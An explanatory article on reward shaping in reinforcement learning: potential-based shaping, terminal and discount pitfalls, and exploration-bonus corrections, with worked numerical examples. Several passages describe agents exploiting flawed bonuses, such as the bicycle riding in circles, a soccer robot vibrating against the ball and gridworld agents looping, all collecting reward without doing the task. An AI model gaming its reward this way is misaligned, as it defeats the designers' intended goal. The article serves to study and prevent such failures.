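# Reward shaping, advice and shields built on imperfect domain knowledge

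## How designers guide a learning agent, and how their knowledge can be wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a board game, a simulated factory or a real house, and receives numerical scores for the results, but nobody shows it the correct action. The method has produced champion-level players of chess and Go from self-play alone, and engineers use it for robot control, production scheduling and inventory management. It tends to be slow, because an agent that starts from nothing has to succeed by chance before it can learn from success. Designers therefore often add domain knowledge, meaning what they believe about the task before training: facts, rules of thumb, plans, or a model of how the environment behaves. Some of these beliefs are usually wrong, and their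 effect on the agent depends on the kind of mistake and on where in the learning process the designer introduced it.

### States, rewards and Q-values

A household robot might have to carry a cup from the living room to the dishwasher. At each step the robot is in a state s, which describes its position, whether it is holding the cup and which doors are open. It takes an action a, such as rolling forward or closing its gripper, then enters a new state s′ and receives a reward r. The reward is 1 when the robot puts the cup in the dishwasher and 0 on every other step.

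The learner gives less weight to later rewards by multiplying each one by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay. The return from a run is therefore r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return, counted in the original task rewards. Designers may add other rewards during training, but those do not count when evaluating the finished agent.

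The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following a stated policy afterwards. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, illustrates it with a corridor of three squares that has an exit at each end, where only the bottom exit gives a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9 and optimal play afterwards, moving down is worth 1 from the square beside that exit, 0.9 from the middle square and 0.81 from the top square. Moving up from the middle square is worth only 0.729 because it adds two steps. With γ = 1, the extra steps don't reduce the return, so the Q-values for up and down are equal in the middle square and no longer favour the shorter route.

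An agent that has the optimal Q-values needs nothing else, since it can simply take the action with the highest one. Q-learning, a standard method for finding them, starts from arbitrary guesses and corrects one guess after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ open to the agent in the new state, and the learning rate η sets how far the guess moves. The bracket is the difference between a new estimate (the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action) and the old one. If every guess in the corridor starts at zero, η is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and each run goes straight down from the top, the first run changes only the guess for the final move, from 0 to 0.5. The second run raises the guess for the move before it to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225, and the top square gets a value above zero only on the third. In a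 house with thousands of states, values take a long time to spread backward like this, and they cannot start until the robot has reached the dishwasher by luck. Researchers call such a reward sparse, and sparse rewards are the usual reason for adding domain knowledge.

The early guesses are poor, so the agent also has to try actions that look bad. Under the common ε-greedy rule, it takes a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest current Q-value.

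When there are few states, the agent can keep its Q-values in a table with one entry for each state and action. Each update then changes a single entry, and Q-learning provably converges to the optimal values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. A house seen through a camera has far too many states for a table, so a neural network computes the Q-values from a description of the state. Stappert, Lutz and colleagues (2025) point out in *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* that each update changes the network's weights, which shifts the values of many states at once. What the robot learns in one hallway can therefore carry over to a similar one, including its mistakes. Q-learning with a network also has no guarantee of convergence and can diverge. Some other methods,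 such as the widely used proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjust the policy directly instead of deriving it from Q-values.

### Where the knowledge enters

The designer can change the reward. If they know the dishwasher is in the kitchen, they might give the robot a small extra reward, called a shaping reward, for each step toward the kitchen. The robot then has something to learn from before it first delivers a cup. The shaping reward is used only during training.

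Designers can also leave the reward alone and influence which actions the agent chooses. A person or a program recommends "turn left" in the hallway, and the robot then turns left more often than its own Q-values would lead it to. All the other actions stay available, so the robot can learn from experience to ignore bad advice. Shaping rewards and advice are both soft guidance because they make some actions more attractive or more likely without removing any.

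Designers can also shrink the set of actions available to the agent. A rule against rolling onto the staircase is a hard constraint. It sets the probability of that move to zero, and no amount of experience can raise it. Designers write simpler constraints by hand as action masks, and compute others, known as shields, from a safety requirement and a model of the environment.

Designers can use the same knowledge at more than one of these points. In *The Mechanism Matters*, Syed (2026) used a small maze in which the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The knowledge came from a knowledge graph, a collection of facts such as "key opens door". One version turned the graph into a shaping reward for progress (holding the key, having the door open), and another turned it into a mask on the actions for picking up and toggling objects. A third version gave the agent its progress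 as extra inputs, without changing the reward or the actions. The extra inputs made no measurable difference, probably because the agent could already observe most of what they described.

*From Reward Shaping to Q-Shaping* (2024) divides the field differently, into imitation of an expert, residual policies (learned corrections to a hand-made controller), reward shaping and the choice of initial Q-values. The first two act on the agent's choice of actions. Murphy cites a proof linking the last two. For a learner that stores its values in a table, one standard kind of shaping is equivalent to starting with the designer's estimates of how good each state is.

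### Kinds of error

Designers make mistakes even in reward functions meant to define the task. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) proposes eight simple sanity checks, applies them to published reward functions for self-driving cars, and reports near-universal flaws. Guidance based on rules of thumb is unlikely to be more reliable.

The household robot can illustrate the main kinds of mistake.

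| Error | What the designer assumes | What is true of the house |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong ranking of states | The study is nearly as good as the kitchen, because they share a wall | The wall has no door, and the way leads through the hallway |
| Wrong size of the bonus | Ten points per room of progress is a gentle hint | Delivering the cup pays one point |
| False fact | The brass key opens the kitchen | The brass key opens the cellar |
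| Missing fact | Nothing about the sliding door | The sliding door is a second way into the kitchen |
| Wrong model of the dynamics | The robot stops within ten centimetres | On wet tiles it slides for forty |
| Rule too strict | The robot must never cross the bathroom | On some days the bathroom is the only free route |
| Rule too loose | Only the stairs are dangerous | The balcony has a step as well |

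A rule that is too strict forbids some acceptable actions (false prohibitions), while one that is too loose allows some dangerous ones (missed hazards). A single rule can make both errors, and whether it errs may depend on when it is applied. Stappert and colleagues give the example of a rule that limits a factory's production to twice the previous period's demand. This limit is sensible in most weeks but is a false prohibition in the week before demand triples.

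False and missing facts should be treated separately. In Syed's experiments, task-critical facts are deleted in some runs and replaced with wrong ones in others. With a shaping reward, a missing fact usually means a missing bonus, so the agent does about as well as it would have without help. But if a rule forbids every action the knowledge base does not certify, a missing fact bars the agent from the actions that fact would have certified.

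Some of these errors overlap. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell tested an agent on a grid where each move went in the intended direction 80 percent of the time and in a random direction otherwise. Each step gave a reward of −1, so they estimated the value of a square as minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8. A square ten moves away therefore got −12.5. If each attempt had brought only half a square of progress on average, the right figure would have been about −20. The designer's model of the dynamics would then have been wrong, but the estimates would still have ranked the squares correctly, and only their sizes would have been off.

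If a bonus is the wrong size, a designer can scale it down until the bad behaviour disappears. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, object that this also weakens the guidance and does not, in general, guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

### Three harms

Some errors only slow learning. The robot spends its early runs exploring the study because the designer ranked it too high, but the policy with the highest total reward, bonuses included, still delivers cups efficiently. A tabular learner will find that policy given enough further exploration.

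A bonus can also change which policy is optimal. If the robot can earn the bonus for approaching the kitchen, back away and earn it again, going back and forth may score higher than delivering the cup. More training does not fix this, and a better learning algorithm will only find the wrong policy sooner.

If every optimal policy requires an action that a hard constraint forbids, the agent cannot carry out any of them, however long it trains. The reward still describes the task correctly, and the agent may well learn the best policy that the constraint permits.

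The harm an error causes also depends on how the designer's knowledge is used. Suppose the designer has a false belief about which object opens the door in Syed's maze. A shaping reward based on that belief, of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where the potential Φ scores how promising each state looks, can delay learning but doesn't change the optimal policies. If the designer uses the belief to build a mask instead, the mask can forbid the agent from ever picking up the key.

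The standard example of a changed optimum is a simulated bicycle from the 1990s. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, at the Niels Bohr Institute in Copenhagen, first trained an agent to balance it. *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"; Randløv, 1998) reports that the agent received the bicycle's tilt, the rate at which the tilt was changing, and the position and speed of the handlebars. It could turn the handlebars or shift the rider's weight. It fell about 500 times on average before it could stay upright for 1,000 seconds. Randløv and Alstrøm then trained it to ride to a goal as well, as described in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998). In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving toward the goal but did not penalize it for driving away. It rode in circles with a radius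 of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the bonus on the half of each lap that approached the goal, with no penalty on the other half. Retellings sometimes place the circles around the goal instead. Ng and colleagues later traced well-known shaping failures to bonuses not derived from a potential function.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides, illustrates the trap with a few states in a row. Each step gives a reward of −1, the final move into the goal gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for every step in the right direction. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so each pair gains 1. Without discounting, an agent that moves back and forth forever outscores one that takes the 100 and stops. With γ = 0.99 and a start three steps short of the last state, moving back and forth is worth about 51 and going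 to the goal about 103, so going to the goal is still optimal. With γ = 0.999, the values are about 501 and 106, and moving back and forth wins. Whether a bonus of 3 is too large therefore depends on the discount factor.

### When slow learning looks like a changed optimum

When training stops, an agent that has not yet found the right policy can behave exactly like one that has settled on a wrong policy. Suppose that misleading guidance has made three successive moves through a hallway look bad, and that the robot has four actions and explores with ε = 0.1. It takes any given unattractive action with probability 0.1/4 = 0.025, so it makes all three moves in a row about once in 64,000 attempts. The guidance may have left the optimal policy unchanged, but a designer who stops after 120,000 steps, the training budget in Syed's main experiments, could easily see a robot that never enters the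 hallway and conclude that it had learned from the bonus to stay out.

An agent's failure to solve a task by the end of a run is weak evidence that guidance changed the optimum or made it unreachable, because unguided agents fail too. In Syed's key-and-door maze, 21 of 30 unguided runs solved the task within the training budget. The other nine had the correct reward and every action available, so a changed or unreachable optimum can't explain their failure. With correct shaping, 29 of 30 runs succeeded.

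It therefore helps to measure learning speed and final performance separately, as Laud and DeJong (2002) did in *Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* when they varied the accuracy of the prior knowledge given to a simulated walking robot. Longer training can separate the two harms if the budget allows it. A designer who already has a policy that completes the task, perhaps a clumsy hand-written one, can run a quicker check by scoring that policy and the trained agent on the reward used in training, bonuses included. If the failing agent scores higher, the reward favours failure over that way of doing the task, and more training is unlikely to fix the problem. If the existing policy scores higher, the agent has not yet found the better policy, and the optimum may be sound. Under a hard constraint, the designer must first check whether the rule lets the existing policy run.

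## Checking that a shaping reward leaves the best policy unchanged

Comparing a failed agent with a hand-written policy can expose a changed optimum, but only after the designer has spent the training budget. With a shaping reward, the designer can often settle the matter beforehand by looking at its formula. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that a shaping reward of the form

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

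leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever numbers the designer picks for the potential Φ. The agent trains on R + F, and the task reward R has to stay in that sum. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, separates shaping from methods that replace R with a learned or generated reward, which the theorem does not cover.

### Why the potentials cancel

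Suppose a run passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Its discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The step that arrives in s₁ adds γΦ(s₁), and the step that leaves s₁ subtracts the same amount. The terms for every later state cancel in the same way, so after T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the run never ends, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The total is then −Φ(s₀), which depends on the starting state but not on the agent's actions.

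The household robot's designer thought the study was nearly as good as the kitchen. Suppose the hallway has a potential of 0.2 and the study 0.8, with γ = 0.9. Entering the study from the hallway earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.52, which strongly but wrongly encourages the detour. Going back earns 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.62. Discounted to the start, the detour earns 0.52 − 0.558 = −0.038. The robot is back in the hallway two steps late, so the shaping reward from the rest of its run is discounted to 0.81 × (−0.2) = −0.162. The total is −0.2, exactly what the robot would have collected without visiting the study.

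The same cancellation appears in the Q-values. The optimal ones satisfy

Q*(s, a) = E[ R + γ max Q*(s′, a′) ]

where E is the average over the possible next states. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the brackets:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ]

We can move Φ(s′) inside the maximum because it is the same for every action a′. The result is the optimality equation for the shaped task, with R + F as the reward and Q* − Φ as the Q-values. For γ below 1, that equation has only one solution, so shaping subtracts Φ(s) from the optimal Q-value of every action in state s.

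The ranking of actions therefore stays the same even when the potential is absurd. In the three-square corridor, moving down from the middle square was worth 0.9 and moving up 0.729. With a potential of 50 on that square, the values become −49.1 and −49.271, and moving down is still better by 0.171. Klassen notes that the same shift applies to the values of every policy, optimal or not. A policy that falls 0.05 short of the best shaped return also falls 0.05 short of the best return in the original task.

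The Q-value argument assumes that the agent sees the full state, which a robot with a camera does not. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, point out that the cancellation holds for each run separately, so it also covers agents that see only part of the state. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) takes its potentials from a model that interprets images and text. Shaping with these potentials preserves the ordering of policies even if the model's judgements are wrong or change during training.

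### What the converse rules out

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. If no potential Φ gives F the required form, then there is some environment with the same states and actions in which every policy that is optimal with F is suboptimal for the task. The designer's own environment may not have this problem.

A three-state example shows how a shaping reward F that isn't potential-based can change the best policy. From s₁ the agent can go straight to the end or pass through s₂ first. Under a potential-based reward with zero potential at the end, the discounted shaping total is −Φ(s₁) on both routes. Suppose instead that F's discounted total is Δ higher on the detour. In a task whose own discounted rewards total −Δ/2 on the detour and 0 on the direct route, the direct route is best, but adding F makes the detour better by Δ/2.

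A bonus that is not potential-based can still leave the best policy unchanged in a particular environment. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the simplest case, F = R, where the bonus equals the original reward. This doubles every reward and so preserves every ranking, but unlike a potential-based bonus, its total depends on what the agent does. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that in a never-ending task, a designer who knows the transition probabilities can safely use any bonus whose expected value is the same for every state and action. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse and colleagues, 2022) characterises the full set of reward transformations that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. The designer of a bonus that is not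 potential-based therefore needs an argument that it is harmless in the specific environment.

### Terminal states and time limits

When a training run ends, as most do, the shaping rewards don't fully cancel. If the run stops in state s_N, they total γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). The agent's actions affect both where and when the run stops, so γᴺΦ(s_N) can change which policy is best. Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to zero in every terminal state.

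In an example with γ = 0.9, a junction with potential 0 is one step from two exits. Exit A gives a reward of 1 and has potential 0. Exit B gives a reward of 0.5, but the designer has mistakenly left it with a potential of 1. The shaped value of A is 1, and the shaped value of B is 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, so the agent learns to take the worse exit. Any potential above about 0.56 on exit B causes this. Setting B's terminal potential to zero returns its shaped value to 0.5.

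In the never-ending version of the theory, the agent stays in the terminal state forever and receives a shaping reward of γΦ − Φ on each further step. Together, these rewards cancel the γΦ it gained on arrival. Ordinary training code ends the episode at the terminal state, so the agent keeps the γΦ. Giving every terminal state the same nonzero potential does not fix this when γ is below 1, because a positive potential rewards finishing early and a negative one rewards delay.

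Grześ had earlier proposed setting the shaping reward on the final step to zero, and his 2017 paper explains why this fails. The shaping rewards then leave a term in the return that depends on the potential of the last state before the exit, so a difference in potential between the squares in front of the two exits can still change the best policy.

A correct terminal rule can look like a bug because it can give a larger shaping reward for failure than for progress. Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained agents on a nine-by-nine grid crossed by a line of lava with a single gap. One of their potentials was the negative straight-line distance to the goal, scaled to run from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. Halfway along, stepping into the lava gives a shaping reward of about 0.5, while the best step toward the goal gives about 0.12. Yet every run that ends in lava or at the goal receives the same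 discounted shaping total, 1, and only reaching the goal gives a task reward, so lava is never the better choice. Early in training, however, the agents died in it more often.

Sources differ on how to set the potential when a time limit cuts off a run. Grześ requires zero potential wherever a run stops, including at a time limit. Müller and Kudenko (2025) give the same rule in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Khabibullaev and Dandekar instead kept the ordinary potential at their limit of 324 steps. The right choice depends on how the learner treats the cut-off.

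Some learners treat the point where a run is cut off as a true ending and assign no value to anything afterwards. Nothing then cancels the last potential, so the designer should set it to zero. Other learners bootstrap, which means they add their own estimate of the value of the rest of the run. Because they learn from shaped rewards, that estimate approximates V(s_N) − Φ(s_N), where V is the task value and Φ is the potential. The −Φ(s_N) term cancels the last potential, so the designer should keep that potential.

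With γ = 0.9 and a potential of 0.8 at the cut-off, the learner's target is 0.72 too high if the designer keeps the potential and the learner treats the cut-off as the end of the episode. It is 0.72 too low if the designer sets the potential to zero and the learner bootstraps. Over a whole episode, Khabibullaev and Dandekar's leftover shaping term was small because discounting over 324 steps multiplied it by 0.99³²⁴, or about 0.04. With a limit of 20 steps, the factor would be 0.82.

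### The discount factor

The shaping reward must use the same discount factor γ as the learner. In the lecture slides *Shaping*, Parr (2024) remarks that practitioners sometimes leave out γ and reward the difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s). This adds an extra reward of (1 − γ)Φ(s′) at each step, which the agent can collect by staying in states where the potential is high.

Suppose the robot stands beside the dishwasher in a state with potential 2, γ is 0.9, and delivering the cup gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. With the correct formula, delivering is worth 1 − 2 = −1. Standing still gives 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2 per step, or a discounted total of −2 if the robot never moves. Delivering is better by 1, as it is in the task itself. If the shaping formula omits γ, delivering is still worth −1 but standing still is worth 0, so the optimal policy is to hold the cup forever.

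When potentials are negative, as with minus the distance to the goal, shaping with the correct discount gives a small positive reward for every step spent standing still. This doesn't change the discounted ranking, but it inflates the undiscounted totals of long episodes, which can mislead anyone reading training logs. In some of Khabibullaev and Dandekar's failed runs, episodes that timed out collected between 2.51 and 2.77 without discounting, while episodes that reached the goal collected 2.11 to 2.14. With discounting, the goal episodes have the higher totals. A designer who compares two policies on the training reward should therefore discount both totals.

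*PlatoLTL* (2026) deals with tasks written as logical formulas about what must happen over time. Some methods for such tasks discount only the steps on which the agent reaches a state that counts toward satisfying the formula. The potential terms don't cancel under that scheme, so the designer has to discount them at every step, as usual, separately from the task reward.

Processing the reward after shaping can also break the cancellation. Many training programs clip each reward to between −1 and 1. If a program clips R + F, a run that gains five points of potential in one step receives 1, while a run that gains them in ten small steps receives nearly all five.

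### Bonuses for being somewhere or doing something

Many natural-looking bonuses are not differences of potentials. For example, a designer might give the robot a bonus of 0.05 for every step it spends in the kitchen. With γ = 0.99, staying there forever brings a discounted total of 0.05/0.01 = 5, five times the reward for delivering the cup. Parr gives the example of a soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball, which learned to vibrate against it and never tried to score. The designer can safely express that the kitchen is promising by giving it a higher potential, so that the robot receives a bonus when it enters and a penalty when it leaves.

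A bonus for an action, such as 0.05 for turning left, interferes more directly. It raises one action's Q-value relative to the others in the same state, and a potential that depends only on the state can't do that. (Potentials can also depend on actions, under further conditions.)

Rewards written by language models often fall outside the safe form. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) reports that its generated rewards don't enforce the discount correction and may include penalties for stagnation, so they aren't guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. Giving a milestone bonus only once prevents the agent from collecting it repeatedly, but the bonus can still make a route through the milestone look better than a shorter one that avoids it. Bonuses that repeat on every step can favour longer episodes. In a never-ending task, a constant bonus c per step is harmless, since it equals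 γΦ − Φ with Φ = −c/(1 − γ) everywhere. In a task that ends, the terminal potential is zero, so the equality fails on the last step and the same bonus rewards the agent for delaying the end.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar isolated the effect of the reward's form by giving agents the same distance information in two ways. One group received the potential-based reward, and the other received only its positive half, a bonus for each move that reduced the straight-line distance to the goal, with no penalty for moving away. With this bonus, stepping back and forth between two neighbouring squares takes six actions, including turns, and earns up to 0.118 per round. At γ = 0.99, repeating this forever is worth up to 0.118/(1 − 0.99⁶), or about 2.0, while reaching the goal earns at most 1 in task reward.

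No agent learned either task in the 20 runs with the one-sided bonus. The trained policies went in loops in almost every test episode, as the arithmetic for the two neighbouring squares predicts. With the potential-based version of the same signal, all ten agents learned the task with a wall and seven of ten learned the one with lava.

A designer can test an implementation for all these faults without training anything, by recording some runs, including random ones, and adding up the discounted shaping rewards in each. Every run that starts in s₀ and ends in a terminal state should total −Φ(s₀). If a run is cut off at s_T and the potential there is not set to zero, the total should be γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). A wrong terminal potential makes the totals depend on which terminal state the run reaches, a missing discount makes them vary with the time spent in high-potential states, and a one-sided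 bonus makes them grow with every loop.

### When the form is only nearly right

Rounding, noisy sensors or a slightly wrong discount can leave a shaping reward close to potential form without quite having it. Suppose

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + e

where the error e lies between −ε and ε on every step. Over a whole run, the errors add at most ε + γε + γ²ε + …, which equals ε/(1 − γ), and they subtract at most the same amount. The shaped value of any policy is therefore its task value minus Φ(s₀), give or take ε/(1 − γ).

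Let π* be the best policy for the task and π̂ the best policy for the shaped reward. By definition π̂ has at least as high a shaped value as π*. The errors can have raised the value of π̂ by at most ε/(1 − γ) and lowered that of π* by at most the same. The potential Φ(s₀) cancels in the comparison, which leaves

V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ)

where V is the value in the original task. If the learner stops δ short of the best shaped value, δ is added to the right-hand side.

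If the maximum return for a task is 1, an error of 0.01 per step with γ = 0.9 reduces the return by at most 0.2. With γ = 0.99 the bound rises to 2, which is uninformative because it exceeds the maximum return. The error would have to be 0.001 to bring the bound back to 0.2. Short episodes help because errors have less time to accumulate. If every run ends within 20 steps, 1/(1 − γ) becomes (1 − γ²⁰)/(1 − γ), which is about 18 instead of 100 when γ is 0.99, and an error of 0.01 then reduces the return by at most about 0.36.

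The factor of 2 cannot be reduced. Suppose a state has two actions that both lead back to it, the first with a reward slightly below 2ε and the second with a reward of 0. An error of −ε on the first and +ε on the second makes the second look better, so the agent loses almost 2ε on every step.

When the error can only go one way, the bound on the loss has no factor of 2. *IncentRL* (2026) shows that a penalty between 0 and βC_max on each step, where β is its weight, causes a loss of at most βC_max/(1 − γ). If the best action in each state beats every other action by more than this amount, it remains optimal under the penalty. By the argument above, a two-sided error leaves the best action optimal when its lead exceeds 2ε/(1 − γ).

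If the potentials lie between 0 and some maximum M, leaving out the discount can only add reward, by at most (1 − γ)M per step. The resulting policy therefore loses at most M in task value, however close γ is to 1. In the dishwasher example, M was 2 and the robot lost 1. So leaving out the discount is tolerable only if the potentials are small compared with the differences in task value that matter.

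If the bonus came without a potential, the designer can fit a Φ to it by minimizing the largest error over all possible transitions. For a small table of states, this is a linear program, a standard, easily solved optimization problem. Fitting only recorded transitions can understate ε, since the agent may later find others with larger errors.

### Exploration bonuses in potential form

Designers often reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states, which is called intrinsic motivation. In random network distillation (RND), for example, one network learns to predict the output of another whose weights are random and fixed, and the agent gets a larger bonus where the prediction is worse. Such bonuses can distract an agent, which may stop in front of a television showing random images because it can never learn to predict them. The bonus also depends on the training history, so the designer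 cannot simply write it as a potential for each state.

Forbes and colleagues found in 2024 that no explicit potential is necessary. Their method, potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), adds the bonuses F₀, F₁ and so on as usual, then subtracts them all on the last step. Discounting reduces the effect of these late deductions, so the method enlarges each one to compensate. With γ = 0.9 and bonuses of 0.2 and 0.1 on the first two steps of a three-step episode, the shaping reward on the last step is −(0.2/0.81 + 0.1/0.9), or about −0.358. Discounted to the start, that is −0.29, which exactly offsets the discounted bonuses of 0.2 + 0.09.

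Midway through an episode, all the bonuses still to come will later be deducted, so the only shaping left in the agent's future return is the deduction for bonuses it has already received. Its current action cannot change those bonuses, so the ranking of actions stays the same. The terminal potential here is not zero, but the proof needs only the weaker condition that the expected value of γᴺ⁻ᵗΦ_N − Φ_t, the shaping left from step t onward, does not depend on the action at step t. The bonus must not depend on future actions either, which excludes schemes that reward an agent for keeping its options open.

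A steady stream of positive bonuses followed by a large deduction can temporarily teach the agent that the ends of episodes are bad. Forbes and colleagues therefore also tried subtracting the average bonus from each one. They also generalized the method by subtracting each bonus after a fixed delay instead of at the end, and called this generalized reward matching (GRM). They proved that GRM covers every potential-based reward that meets their condition.

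They tested these versions in an eight-by-eight grid where the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The bonus was α/n, where n counts the visits to the current square during the episode. Waiting one extra step reduces the goal's value by a fraction of roughly 1 − γ and adds a bonus of α/(n + 1). With α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, waiting never increases the agent's return. With α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, it does until the agent has been on a square four times. The results for the second setting were as follows.

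| Treatment of the bonus | Average steps per episode at the end | Training steps to convergence |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 634.8 | Did not converge |
| Bonus kept | 62.0 | 6.07 million |
| Taken back at the end | 634.7 | Did not converge |
| Taken back at the end, average subtracted | 51.2 | 1.26 million |
| Taken back after 10 steps | 37.6 | 1.18 million |
| Taken back after 10 steps, average subtracted | 38.0 | 1.19 million |
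| Taken back after 1 step | 35.7 | 5.86 million |
| Taken back after 1 step, average subtracted | 37.5 | 1.67 million |

The agent that kept its bonus settled on routes nearly twice as long as the best ones, which fits the calculation that waiting yields a higher return. But the agent in the fourth row also took 51 steps, even though its optimal policy was provably unchanged, so long routes alone don't show that a bonus has changed the optimal policy.

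In a small cliff-walking grid, where exploration was easy and the bonus unnecessary, plain Q-learning found the optimal 13-step route after about 500 episodes. With an unmodified RND bonus, the agent took about 4,000 episodes to earn similar rewards, and its final route was longer than optimal. Subtracting each bonus one step later led the agent back to the optimal route consistently across ten runs.

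The method failed in long episodes. Forbes and colleagues (2025) tested it on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which rewards are so rare that agents need an exploration bonus to find them. An episode can last 4,500 steps, and with γ = 0.99 the final deduction has to grow by a factor of about 10¹⁹. They observed rewards of that size. The agent almost immediately settled on standing still and never scored a point. In the earlier grid, where episodes lasted at most 640 steps, the factor was at most about 600.

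Subtracting the bonus one step later avoided the explosion, but agents trained this way scored significantly lower than agents with plain RND. Policy-invariant explicit shaping, which shrinks the bonus to zero by the middle of training, worked well until the bonus faded, but then scores fell and did not recover. All these methods preserve the optimal policy in theory, but none of them beat a bonus without that guarantee.

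Their replacement, action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS), adjusts the bonus instead of taking it back. The learner keeps separate value estimates for the task and for the bonus. If an action is worse than the current policy for the task but the bonus would make it look as good or better, ADOPS lowers the bonus until the action looks slightly worse. If the action is at least as good for the task but the bonus would make it look worse, ADOPS raises the bonus. Otherwise it leaves the bonus unchanged. ADOPS allows rewards without potential form, including the example F = R, and works in tasks that never end.

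The proof assumes exact values for the current policy and a learner that never settles on a policy it could improve by changing one action. In practice a neural network estimates those values, and its estimates are poor early in training. Forbes and colleagues therefore also tested a version that phases in the corrections. It scored highest of all the methods, and its lead over plain RND was statistically significant (p = 0.038, with 20 runs each).

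## Why a valid but wrong potential can still ruin training

A potential-based shaping reward can still leave the agent worse off than no shaping. The invariance theorem covers only finished policies, so it doesn't limit how long a learner takes to find the best one. For learners that keep their Q-values in a table, the potential's effect during learning is known exactly.

### A potential is a first guess

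Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two Q-learners. One starts with a table of values Q₀(s, a) and receives the shaping reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) in addition to the task reward. The other receives only the task reward but starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s), which adds the state's potential to the initial value of every action. If both go through the same states, actions and task rewards, each update changes the two tables by the same amount.

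The proof is by induction. Suppose the changes have been equal so far. The shaped learner's next correction, before multiplying by the learning rate η, is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

In the other table, every entry for s′ is higher by Φ(s′), and the entry for (s, a) is higher by Φ(s). The ordinary correction r + γ max Q′(s′, a′) − Q′(s, a) therefore has the same value, so the changes to the two tables remain equal.

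Within any one state, the two learners' Q-values differ by the same constant for every action, so a rule such as ε-greedy, which depends only on the differences between Q-values, also gives both learners the same action probabilities. Wiewiora concluded that a designer using a Q-table should set the initial Q-values instead of adding a shaping reward. The equivalence requires a fixed potential and applies to learners that don't build a model of the environment. *Potential-Based Shaping in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Asmuth, Littman and Zinkov, 2008) redefined shaping for learners that do.

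A wrong potential acts like wrong initial Q-values, which the agent has to correct through experience. If the estimate for the next state is correct, each update with learning rate η multiplies the error in a Q-value by 1 − η. Removing 90 percent of the error then takes 4 updates with η = 0.5 and 22 with η = 0.1. It usually takes longer because the estimate for the next state is wrong too.

### Overwriting the guess in a chain of three rooms

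Suppose the study, the hallway and the kitchen lie in a row, and the household robot starts each run in the hallway. From the study it can only go back to the hallway. In the kitchen it can only load the dishwasher, which earns a reward of 1 and ends the run. The designer wrongly believes the dishwasher is in the study, and chooses potentials of 1 for the study, 0.5 for the hallway and 0 for the kitchen. We set γ = 0.9 and η = 0.5. Instead of adding the shaping reward, we can start each room's Q-values at its potential. The robot always takes the action with the highest Q-value, and it happens to try the study first.

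| Move | Calculation | New Q-value |
|---|---|---|
| Hallway to study | 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 | 0.700 |
| Study to hallway | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.700 | 0.815 |
| Hallway to study | 0.5 × 0.700 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.815 | 0.717 |
| Study to hallway | 0.5 × 0.815 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.717 | 0.730 |

A learner with shaping rewards and zero initial values would get a reward of 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.4 for the first move and raise its Q-value from 0 to 0.2. This increase of 0.2 is the same as the increase from 0.5 to 0.7.

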